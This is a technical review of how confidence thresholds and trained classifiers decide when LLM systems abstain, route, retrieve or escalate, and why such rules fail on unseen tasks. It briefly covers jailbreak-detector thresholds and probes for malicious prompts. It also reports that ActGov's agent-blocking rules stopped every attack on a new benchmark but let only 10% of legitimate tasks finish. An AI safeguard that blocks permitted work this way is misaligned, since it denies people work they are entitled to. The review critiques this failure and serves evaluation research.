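# The brittleness of confidence thresholds and trained classifiers on unseen tasks

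## Decision policies in language-model systems

Systems built on large language models often use a rule to decide whether to give the user a model's answer. A cheap model writes an answer, and the system assigns it a score meant to track how likely it is to be right. If the score is above a cut-off, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the system passes the question to a larger, more expensive model or declines to answer. Engineers usually tune the rule on a few tasks and then leave it unchanged, but it can behave quite differently on other kinds of task.

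Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, simulated a system that passes a small model's low-confidence decisions to a larger model, using 2,100 marking decisions from Khan Academy. For each decision, a model reads a high-school student's conversation with a chatbot about a mathematics problem and judges whether the student has met one criterion of a rubric. The small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gives a verdict and then a probability, from 0 to 100, that the verdict is correct. If the probability is below 77, Claude Opus 4.6 marks the case instead, which happened in 7% of cases. The system's agreement with the majority of three human raters, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement), was 0.802, compared with 0.819 when Opus marked everything. Running Haiku on every case ($1.64 per thousand decisions) and Opus on 7% of them ($9.49 per thousand)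 cost about $2.30 per thousand decisions, 76% less than using Opus for everything.

The cut-off of 77 is specific to that pair of models, though. The same selection procedure gave a cut-off of 80 for a pair of GPT-5.4 models, where it escalated 47% of cases, and 99 for a pair of Gemini 3.1 models.

A rule like this is a *decision policy*: a map from what a system observes about a query, or about a partly written answer, to an action. Several common decisions have the same form:

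- *Abstain.* The system replies "I don't know" when its answer is probably wrong.
- *Stop reasoning.* Many models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and the system cuts the chain short once further steps look unlikely to help.
- *Retrieve.* The system searches for documents before answering, or skips the search.
- *Choose a model.* A *router* picks which of several models will answer.
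- *Hand over.* An agent passes the work to a stronger agent or to a person, sometimes halfway through.

In *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that the underlying object is the same throughout and that mainly the set of actions changes. In their example, a medical system asked what a chest X-ray shows could answer, look up earlier cases, defer to a specialist model or abstain. Researchers have nonetheless studied each action separately and favoured a different kind of rule for each.

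### From reject options to routers

Abstention is the earliest of these decision policies. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best possible rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system and a general relation between its error and rejection rates. *Learning with Rejection* credits Chow with the first study of that trade-off and gives a later example, a spoken-dialogue system that routes a caller to a human representative. Burleigh notes that automated essay marking adopted the idea well before today's language models, sending low-confidence essays to human raters.

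Cascades defer to another model instead of a human. In computer vision, fast early classifiers rejected obvious negatives so that slower ones had fewer inputs to process. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, trace the use of cascades from vision to language processing and note that a simple confidence threshold often performs as well as more elaborate training schemes. FrugalGPT brought learned cascades to large language models. It queries models in order of increasing cost and stops when a scorer rates an answer as adequate.

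Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, define routing as a single choice of model for each query, and cascading as a sequence that escalates when a response looks insufficient. RouteLLM, one of the routers they survey, predicts from the query whether a strong model would beat a weak one. Its training data include human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. This kind of router chooses before any model answers, so it cannot switch after a bad answer, while a cascade must call its models in a fixed order. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) removes both restrictions with a learned policy that can stop or call another model at each step. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) lets a junior model hand over partway through an answer that looks likely to fail.

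### The two standard rules

The simpler rule is a *fixed threshold*:

act if s(x) < t.

Here x is whatever the system can observe, s(x) is a *score*, a number meant to track how likely the answer is to be right, and t is a cut-off chosen on some tasks and applied unchanged to others. To "act" is to do something other than let the model's answer stand. For scores that measure uncertainty, the inequality is reversed.

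People choose the cut-off t in different ways. Burleigh took the cheapest cut-off that kept kappa within 0.02 of the larger model's. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adopts a more careful procedure from earlier work, which uses a calibration set of questions with known answers. The procedure tries candidate cut-offs from 0.999 downwards. At each one, it counts the questions whose score clears the cut-off and the wrong answers among them, then computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It selects a cut-off whose bound stays within a tolerated error α. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number picked in advance, at least a share 1 − α of the answers above the cut-off will then be right. This guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same source as the calibration set.

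The other standard rule is a *static classifier*, a model trained once on labelled decisions from some tasks and not updated in use:

act if g(f(x)) predicts that acting is right.

The function f turns the case into a list of features, and g is the trained model. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) built a typical classifier of this kind for a system that answers questions about a passage. Their f produces seven features: the lengths of the passage and the proposed answer, and the five highest probabilities the answering model gives candidate answers. Their g is a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on 3,200 examples to predict whether the answering model is right.

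This classifier outputs a probability that the system compares with a cut-off, so adding a classifier rarely removes the threshold. The classifier replaces the raw score with a learned one, which can correct the raw score's faults provided they look the same on the next task. Some routers keep learning in use, but Wu and colleagues describe the standard arrangement as optimised offline and static in deployment.

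### Where the scores come from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The scores that take the least computation come directly from these probabilities. One is the probability of the chosen answer. Another is the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is zero when a single token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out.

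Token entropy can fail completely as a measure of confidence. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) measured it in models with at most about a billion parameters and found a mean below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and model pair, for both right and wrong answers. These models tend to reply with a bare "A" or "Yes" and give that one token nearly all the probability. The accuracy figures are rough because the study covers only four small models, with 20 to 50 questions per combination, but the entropy is too uniformly low for small samples to explain.

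Agreement between samples is a score that takes more computation. The system asks the same question several times with some randomness, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups, called *semantic entropy*. In one of Mudgal's examples, the correct choice was B and the model answered D with a token entropy of zero. Five fresh samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Their shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits, above the cut-off of 1.343, so the system sent the question to a larger model, which answered B. Sampling used around 640 tokens a query, while a single answer uses between 2 and 120. It also misses some errors. Gemma3-1B gave consistent answers that were wrong, and its score almost never changed.

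Mudgal set the cut-offs separately for each dataset, so the same split among sampled answers can lead to different decisions. With five samples, semantic entropy can take only seven values, and a four-to-one split gives 0.722 bits. On the dataset just described, where the cut-off is 1.343, the system returns the majority answer for that split. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the cut-off for the same model was 0.685, so the system sends the question to the larger model.

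*Stated confidence* requires only the model's text, which is useful when a provider hides token probabilities, as Anthropic's interface does. Its quality varies a lot between models. Burleigh measured it with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing). Claude Haiku reached 0.857 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.678. Gemini used only three distinct confidence values across all 2,100 decisions, which leaves few useful places to set a threshold.

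The remaining source is the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Moslem and Kelleher describe a translation router that uses a small translation model's internal representation of the prompt to choose a model before any translation is generated.

Shaikh points out that a raw signal such as entropy is evidence about correctness, but that converting it into a probability still has to be learned from labelled cases. This applies to all of the above.

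### Chow's rule

Where should the cut-off sit? For abstention there is an exact answer. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs c, somewhere between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering then has an expected cost of

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p,

and abstaining costs c whatever happens. Answering is at least as good when 1 − p ≤ c, which is to say when

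p ≥ 1 − c.

Under Chow's rule, if the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer whenever it has at least an 80% chance of being right. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the general form, in which the penalty for abstaining may vary by input.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a way to grade language models that applies the same rule in different units. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, and it gets 1 point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p > t, so t corresponds to 1 − c.

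Handing over to a stronger model changes the formula slightly, because the stronger model also makes mistakes. Say it is right with probability q, an error costs L and the handover costs γ. Shaikh compares γ + (1 − q)L with (1 − p)L and gets a cut-off of q − γ/L at the point where the junior model has finished its work. With a perfect senior model, q = 1, this is Chow's rule again with c = γ/L. (Real senior models are better on some questions than on others, so the benefit of acting varies even among cases with equal p.)

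These policies all require p, the true probability of being right on the task at hand. Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that people usually lack this in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

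The requirement can be relaxed a little. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that with c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96, since the decision depends only on which side of the cut-off, 1 − c = 0.8, p falls. A score that only ranks answers correctly is therefore enough, with some cut-off t on the score replacing 1 − c. But developers cannot calculate t from c alone. They have to find it from labelled examples, as the score at which accuracy on the task those examples came from drops to 1 − c. If they then keep t fixed, the rule is optimal on another task only if accuracy there crosses 1 − c at the same score.

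### Calibration and coverage

Scores are *calibrated* when they match how often the answers are correct, so that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, following Dawid, illustrates this with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5, then a strong question-answering model, was accurate but poorly calibrated. GPT-4, by contrast, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but later reinforcement learning can make a model less well calibrated.

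Calibration alone does not make a confidence score useful. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and assigns every answer a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Burleigh argues that calibrated values mean the same thing across settings, so a threshold tuned in one setting is more likely to work in another. This is true only if the scores are also calibrated in the new setting. Suppose two tasks have equal numbers of answers scored 0.8, and 95% of these answers are right on one task and 65% on the other. Across both tasks, 80% are right, so the score looks perfectly calibrated. But if a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c = 0.2, answering these questions on the weaker task gives an average loss of 0.35, which is worse than abstaining.

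*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the policy accepts the model's own answer. It was 93% in the Khan Academy simulation with the Claude models. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises the error rate among the answers given, so a coverage figure means little without the accuracy. Kamath and colleagues, who report both, trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and a different dataset. At 80% accuracy, a threshold on the model's own probability covered 48.2% of questions. The random forest covered 53.7% when trained on SQuAD alone, and 56.1% when half its training data came from a third dataset. A perfect selector would have covered 74.9%.

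### New questions and new tasks

An unfamiliar question may come from a task on which the policy was tuned or from a *held-out task*, one from which no example was used to train, tune or select the policy. Past performance is a fair guide in the first case, up to sampling error, but not necessarily in the second. Burleigh checked the first case by choosing the threshold on four fifths of the decisions and testing it on the rest, and kappa for the Claude pair was 0.804, practically the same as before. But all those decisions came from the same four mathematics items, so the check does not show how well the threshold would work on essays or chemistry.

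*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), from the older literature, draws a related distinction between *ambiguity rejection*, for cases in a region where the model cannot reliably recover the right answer, and *novelty rejection*, for cases too unlike the training data. Most ordinary classifiers learn how answers depend on inputs but not which inputs are common, so their confidence can flag an ambiguous case but has no built-in way to flag a novel one.

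Abstaining on everything unfamiliar would be safe but would reject many correct answers, since, as Kamath and colleagues point out, models often get a fair share of unfamiliar questions right. A stricter threshold is not a general remedy either, because confidence scores on unfamiliar tasks can be too high or too low. Kamath and colleagues found their model overconfident on unfamiliar datasets. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) trained classifiers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to predict whether a model knows an answer. On other tasks, the classifiers' predictions were somewhat informative but mostly too low. On Lambada they were uniformly low, so a threshold carried over from TriviaQA would have rejected good answers along with bad. Training the classifiers on more varied tasks improved their calibration but turned the underconfidence into overconfidence.

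## How performance on unseen tasks is measured

Good results on familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones, so researchers hold out whole tasks from training and test the decision policy on them.

### Three ways to hold out tasks

The simplest protocol leaves out one task at a time. With K tasks, it runs as follows:

1. Set one task aside.
2. Train the policy and choose its threshold on the other K − 1 tasks.
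3. Run the finished policy on the task set aside and record the result.
4. Start again with a different task set aside, until every task has had its turn.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared ordinary cross-validation with leaving out whole datasets, using probes that classify prompts as malicious or harmless from a language model's activations. Across 17 datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can do well in cross-validation just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. But the datasets that mix both kinds also showed sizeable gaps, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

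Leaving out one task is too lenient a test if the remaining tasks include near-copies of it. MMLU, for example, is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and a policy tested on one subject may have trained on the other 56. Leaving out the whole family of related tasks avoids this problem. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) does this for routers, treating each source benchmark as a family. It uses two collections of recorded model answers, RouterBench with seven families and SPROUT with six. One of its routers finds the 100 training prompts closest in meaning to a new prompt and picks the model that did best on them. When the training data includes the new prompt's own family, 95.5% of those neighbours on RouterBench come from that family, so the test mostly measures how well the router handles familiar material.

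The third protocol trains or tunes on one task and tests on all the others, which gives K(K − 1) results, one for each ordered pair of tasks. In *Lowest Span Confidence*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for detecting wrong answers on one of four question-answering datasets and applied them unchanged to the other three, for 96 transfers. After transfer, the best score they tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on right answers and the accuracy on wrong ones) of 69.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Averages for individual pairs of datasets ranged from 62.4% to 75.1%.

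Performance can depend heavily on which dataset in a pair is used to build the detector and which is used to test it. In surveillance video, *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.384 for anomaly detectors built on one dataset and tested on another, and 0.589 with the two datasets swapped. A single number for how similar two tasks are could not predict both results.

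Training on few tasks does not always lower accuracy much. *Consilience* (2026) describes a controller that manages communication between language-model agents. After training on five tasks, the controller reached an average accuracy of 0.73 on 60 others, compared with 0.77 for a version trained on all the tasks.

### Why nobody may tune on the held-out task

A task is no longer held out once any choice depends on it. Such choices include the threshold, the features, when to stop training, and which of several policies to publish.

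Research on image classifiers ran into this problem earlier. In *domain generalisation*, a classifier trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs and sketches, and then faces a kind it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, pointed out that many papers did not say how they had chosen their settings, which left open the possibility that they had used the test data. Their testbed, DomainBed, compared three ways of choosing:

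- *Training-domain validation* keeps back some examples from each training domain and picks the settings that do best on them.
- *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* holds out each training domain in turn, picks the settings with the best average, and retrains on all the training domains.
- *Oracle selection* picks the settings that do best on examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included it for comparison and do not consider it a valid benchmark.

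Ordinary training, which just minimises error over all the training data, averaged 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9% under these rules respectively. None of the more specialised methods beat it by more than one percentage point on average under any one rule.

Oracle selection can be misleading, as the results on Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, show. With oracle selection, which uses data from the test domain, a method called invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2%, almost 12 points above the 58.5% for ordinary training. With training-domain validation, which does not use that data, the method had no lead, scoring 51.8% against 52.0% for ordinary training.

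DomainBed gives little reason to avoid leave-one-domain-out selection, which did worst even though it imitates the real test most closely. Most of its shortfall for ordinary training comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ordinary training averages 69.5% with training-domain validation and 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out selection.

Torti and colleagues use nested leave-one-family-out testing for most of their routers. In each round, they choose the router's settings by holding out each remaining family in turn, without using the test family. They did not choose the language model layer that their improved router reads this way. They fixed it after exploratory analysis on RouterBench. They report that other layers give similar results, but SPROUT is the cleaner test of that router because they did not use it to choose the layer.

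### Average, worst task and regret

Let G_k be a policy's gain on task k, meaning its result minus the result of some baseline, such as never acting. The two most common summaries over K tasks are

average gain = (G₁ + … + G_K) / K

worst-task gain = min(G₁, …, G_K).

Suppose one policy gains 6, 5 and 4 percentage points on three held-out tasks and loses 9 on a fourth. Its average gain is +1.5 points and its worst-task gain is −9. Another policy that gains 1 point on every task has a lower average gain but doesn't reduce performance on any of them.

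Which policy is better depends partly on how often each task comes up. If a share w of all questions comes from the fourth task, and the other three share the rest equally, the first policy gains 5(1 − w) − 9w = 5 − 14w on average. The first policy is therefore ahead when all four tasks are equally common (w = 25%), the two are level at about 36%, and the cautious one is ahead beyond that. A developer who cannot predict whether the fourth task's share will be above or below 36% cannot choose between these two policies on the average alone.

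Averages can also hide a failure on a small task. RouterBench has 34,771 questions, and only 80 of them come from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks. If a router's quality score fell from 1 to 0 on all 80, the average over all questions would drop by only 0.0023. For one of their comparisons, Torti and colleagues also report averages that weight each family equally, which makes such a failure much easier to see.

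The worst-task figure has its own weakness, which is that a single odd or badly marked task can decide it. Reporting every task's result costs little and lets readers judge for themselves. (Some training methods aim at the worst group directly.)

*Regret* is how much worse the policy's chosen action turns out than the best available action. With the abstention costs used earlier (1 for a wrong answer, 0.2 for abstaining), a wrong answer has a regret of 0.8, and abstaining when the model was right has a regret of 0.2. Average regret on a task measures how far the policy falls short of the best possible decisions, which a gain over a baseline does not show. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) uses regret to compare policies that decide when to intervene in an agent's work. Moving those policies from one agent model to another barely raised their regret, but the same tasks may have been used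 with both models, so this is weak evidence about new tasks.

Zero regret is usually impossible, because the best action is known only in hindsight. If eight models guess independently and at random on questions with four options, each is right 25% of the time, but at least one is right on 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, of the questions. A router with perfect hindsight would therefore score 90%, but no real router could beat 25% on average.

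*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) separates the gain possible with hindsight from the gain possible using only the information available before answering. In its tests of eight small models, the best single model answered 60.7% of MMLU questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 91.3%. Across four benchmarks, the best practical router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap between these two measures. Nobody knows how much of the rest any router could recover, so these results don't show how far the router fell short of what was possible.

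### Comparison with constant policies

Every evaluation of a decision policy should include the policies that ignore the question. For most decisions, these are "always act" and "never act". For a router, these policies send every question to the same model. If never acting is the baseline, a negative worst-task gain means users with that task would be better off without the policy.

Always using the same model is hard to beat on unseen tasks. Torti and colleagues score routers by answer quality minus a cost penalty, averaged over 13 penalty sizes. On familiar SPROUT families, the nearest-neighbour router scored 0.8187 and the best single model 0.7868. On held-out families, the router scored 0.7529, slightly below the single model's 0.7575. On RouterBench the two were nearly tied, at 0.6615 and 0.6618. Some other routers did better, and one based on ridge regression beat the single model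 on both collections. When cost was left out of the score, however, no router beat the single model on held-out families. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which compared 33 models on 21 datasets, likewise found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

The comparison also reveals policies that prevent attacks by preventing most legitimate work too. *ActGov* (2026) generates rules that block dangerous actions by an agent. When the rules were applied to an unfamiliar benchmark, no attack succeeded, but a rule that blocked every action would achieve the same result. The agent completed only 10% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 60% under rules made for that benchmark and 76.7% with no defence.

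Researchers must choose the constant policy without using the test data. Torti and colleagues pick the single model that performs best on the training families. Picking it after seeing the held-out results would give the baseline an advantage that no developer has in practice.

### Ranking and operating point

A fixed threshold works on a new task only if the score still ranks right answers above wrong ones and the threshold still falls at a sensible place in that ranking. The threshold determines the *operating point*, which is the policy's coverage and error rate. A good ranking and a good operating point can each carry over to a new task without the other.

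AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount, even if the threshold no longer works. Suppose that on the tuning task every right answer scores 0.8 and every wrong one 0.6, and the developer sets the threshold at 0.7. On a new task, right answers score 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4. The AUROC is 1 on both tasks because right answers always score higher than wrong ones, but the old threshold rejects every answer on the new task.

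A threshold can also meet its error limit when the confidence score is unrelated to correctness. If a model gets 95% of its answers right on the new task and its score there is pure noise, the AUROC is 0.5. Any threshold on that score will accept right and wrong answers at about the same rate, so about 5% of the accepted answers will be wrong. This meets a 10% error limit, but only because the task is easy.

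Qiao and colleagues tested perplexity, which averages a model's uncertainty over its whole answer. With Llama-2-7B, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.82 on TriviaQA but 0.32 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to have lower perplexity than correct ones, so the usual rule of accepting low-perplexity answers would have failed at any cut-off. *Divergent Paths* (2026) found a smaller drop for a model that predicts whether an agent will succeed. Its AUROC was 0.10 to 0.26 lower on benchmarks absent from training, and adding a second, unrelated benchmark to the training data barely helped.

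Fomin's probes still ranked prompts fairly well on unseen datasets, but the threshold that worked best on the pooled results was 0.01, far from the customary 0.5. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes the same danger for jailbreak detectors, which flag attempts to get around a model's safety training. Developers choose a threshold that keeps false alarms on harmless prompts below a set limit, but false alarms may exceed that limit when the harmless prompts change.

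An evaluation can separate the effect of a misplaced threshold from that of poor ranking by reporting two results for each held-out task, one with the threshold carried over from training and one with the best threshold for that task. The difference between them is the performance lost to the misplaced threshold. Any shortfall that remains with the best threshold comes from the ranking. Choosing the best threshold requires the test task's labels, so the second result is a diagnostic and cannot count as the policy's performance.

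A wide safety margin can keep a threshold's failure rate acceptable on a new dataset. *CARE* (2026) moved thresholds for catching omissions in medical summaries between datasets, with a limit of 15% on how often they failed. The failure rate stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other. The rates had been well below the limit on the original datasets, which left room for them to rise. But a threshold certified for one dataset balanced workload and risk poorly on another.

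### How much a few tasks can show

Many of these evaluations have fewer than ten held-out tasks, which supports only a weak claim about the next one. Suppose a developer fixes one policy in advance and runs it on n tasks, each an independent draw from the population of tasks it will later face, with results between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that the observed average lies within

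√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

of the true average over that population. With 6 tasks this margin is 0.55, and with 100 it is 0.14. An average of 0.70 on six tasks is therefore compatible with a true average as low as 0.15. Getting the margin down to 0.05 would take 738 tasks.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most spread-out results possible, but real results are often closer together. If results on six tasks have a standard deviation of 0.05, a conventional t-interval has a margin of only about 0.05. However, that interval assumes the results are roughly normally distributed, and six similar results cannot rule out an occasional task on which the policy fails badly. Hoeffding's guarantee also does not strictly apply to leave-one-task-out results, because each round trains a different policy on overlapping data.

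For worst-case claims, a more useful measure is the share of future tasks on which a policy would meet some minimum standard. If the policy passes all n independently drawn tasks, we can be 95% confident that it would pass at least a share 0.05^(1/n) of the population they were drawn from. This lower bound is 61% for 6 tasks, so the policy could still fail more than a third of future tasks. For 100 tasks it is 97%.

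This calculation treats the result on each task as exact. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) instead use repeated runs to compute a cautious lower bound on performance for each task. They count how many of these bounds meet the required standard and use the count to derive a guarantee about the next task, allowing for the chance that some of the bounds are wrong. More runs tighten the bound for each task, but they cannot make up for having few tasks. The guarantee holds only if the next task comes from the same population as the sampled ones.

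A narrow interval can therefore be misleading. Torti and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.6583 to 0.6651 for the nearest-neighbour router on held-out RouterBench families. The interval is narrow because RouterBench has 34,771 questions. It describes how the score might vary with other questions from the same seven families, but the score on an eighth family could fall far outside it.

Even comparing two systems on a fixed set of tasks can require running most of the set. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed finished agent benchmarks to find what share of the tasks was enough to reliably identify the better of two agents. A "task" here is a single problem, such as one software bug. The share was 15% on AppWorld and 90% on SWE-bench Verified, while on SWE-bench Lite even 95% was too few. Huang limits these results to the benchmarks as they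 stand and does not extend them to future tasks.

### Why the lowest score is too low

The lowest of several measured scores tends to understate the true worst score among the tasks tested. Suppose a policy has a true accuracy of 0.70 on each of ten tasks, and a researcher tests it on 100 questions per task. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 0.046. The lowest of the ten measurements is on average about 0.63, which is 1.54 standard errors below the true accuracy. The researcher would report a weak task 7 points below the rest when no such task exists. With 1,000 questions per task, the lowest measurement is on average about 0.68.

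The simplest remedy is to use the first batch of questions to find the apparent worst task and a new batch to measure it. In the example, the new batch would give 0.70 on average. If several tasks have scores close to the lowest, it makes sense to retest all of them, since the task that scored lowest may not be the true worst.

Shihab and colleagues prove that a confidence interval can be invalid if it is computed on the same data used to pick the best model, and that picking the model with independent data restores the interval's guarantee. Where fresh data are unavailable, they use wider intervals that hold for all the candidates at once. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they estimated the gap between the best single model and perfect hindsight at 9.7 points. The naive interval was 6.6 to 13.6 points, and the valid one was 1.6 to 18.1. The same method works for the worst of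 ten tasks. Giving each task a 99.5% interval keeps the chance that any of the ten intervals misses its true value to at most 5%.

Training the same policy twice can also give different results, and a search over settings may succeed by luck, so some studies repeat both. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, which meant training 45,900 networks. The number of runs should be fixed beforehand. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) warn robotics researchers against testing until they have seen enough successes, because doing so invalidates the usual confidence bounds.

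Fresh questions correct the estimate for a tested task, but a policy may still do much worse on an untested task than on the worst tested one.

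## Why a fixed threshold shifts in meaning between tasks

The same threshold on the same score can let through 3% errors on one task and 23% on another. Three things can change between the tasks:

- *Accuracy.* The model gets a larger or smaller share of the questions right.
- *Scale.* Scores run higher or lower overall, for right and wrong answers alike.
- *Relation to correctness.* The score separates right answers from wrong ones better or worse than before.

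A new task often changes all three at once. Separating them helps because moving the threshold repairs only some of the damage.

### The error rate among accepted answers

Let π be the model's accuracy on a task, meaning the share of all questions it gets right. Let a be the share of right answers that the threshold accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

coverage = πa + (1 − π)b

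error rate among accepted answers = (1 − π)b / (πa + (1 − π)b).

Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. On a task where the model is right 80% of the time, it accepts 64 right answers and 2 wrong ones per 100 questions. Coverage is 66%, and 3% of accepted answers are wrong. On a task where the model is right 30% of the time, the same threshold accepts 24 right answers and 7 wrong ones. Coverage is 31%, and 23% of accepted answers are wrong. The score separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on both tasks, so comparing AUROCs would not reveal the problem.

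The reason is easier to see in the ratio of wrong to right answers among those accepted, which is

(1 − π)/π × b/a.

The threshold controls only b/a. The other factor belongs to the task, and it rises more than ninefold here, from 1/4 to 7/3.

The table below compares this fall in accuracy with the other two changes. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The last column gives the coverage that remains if the developer moves the threshold to bring the error rate among accepted answers back to 3%.

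| Change from the tuning task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Coverage | Error rate among accepted | Coverage at a 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 66% | 3% | 66% |
| Accuracy falls from 80% to 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% | 23% | 9% |
| Every score rises by the same amount | 95% | 32% | 82% | 8% | 66% |
| Score separates right from wrong less well | 60% | 40% | 56% | 14% | 0.01% |

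Moving the threshold fully corrects for a change in the scale of the confidence scores. If accuracy has fallen, moving the threshold restores the error rate, but the system answers far fewer questions. If the score poorly separates correct answers from incorrect ones, keeping the error rate at 3% leaves almost no answers to accept.

### When accuracy changes

A fall in accuracy can also spoil calibration. Suppose a score is calibrated on the task with 80% accuracy. A score of 0.8 there doesn't help predict whether an answer is right, because it matches the average accuracy. If the distributions of scores for right and wrong answers stay the same on the task with 30% accuracy, an answer scored 0.8 is right only 30% of the time, and one scored 0.95 is right 67% of the time.

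Accuracy can also fall because the new task has more hard questions. If the model gives its answers to them suitably low scores, an answer scored 0.8 is still right 80% of the time, and Chow's rule still makes the best decision on each question. But the average error rate among accepted answers can exceed a set limit, because more of those answers score just above the cut-off.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They chose thresholds on ARC-Challenge that should keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10%. Easy, medium and hard questions each made up a third of the set used to choose the thresholds, but half of the test questions were hard. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of random trials, compared with 11% when the mix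 stayed the same. They defined difficulty by the model's own score, so the new mix changed how common each score was but not how often answers with that score were right. When they used another model's score instead, the error rate exceeded 10% in 31% of trials.

### When the scale changes

Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, built a gate that decides whether a model should search Wikipedia before it answers. The model first writes 20 tokens without any documents, and the system searches if their average entropy is above a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.80 appears in their results for two datasets and two models:

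| Model | Dataset | Questions that triggered a search | Accuracy with no searches | Accuracy with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 2.8% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 12.4% | 20.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 52.4% | 80.8% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PopQA | 76.0% | 35.2% | 28.8% |

PopQA's questions are about obscure people and things, so more searches there are reasonable. But difficulty cannot explain the gap between the models. Without searching, Llama answered more questions correctly than Qwen on both datasets, yet its entropy exceeded the cut-off far more often. The 0.80 cut-off evidently corresponds to a different level of uncertainty in each model.

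The cut-off was more consistent across the two datasets, helping Qwen on both and hurting Llama on both. This is mild evidence that a gate can carry over between similar question-answering tasks when the model stays the same. However, Wang and colleagues picked their cut-offs after trying a range of values on these datasets, so neither was held out. They also warn that thresholds may shift with models, prompts or domains.

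The number of options in a question can change the scale too. Salem and colleagues score an answer by −ln p, where p is the probability of the chosen option after the options' probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The chosen option is always the most probable one, so with four options p is at least 1/4 and the score is at most 1.39. With ten options the score can reach 2.30. A cut-off of 1.5 would accept every answer to a four-option question but reject the least certain answers to a ten-option one.

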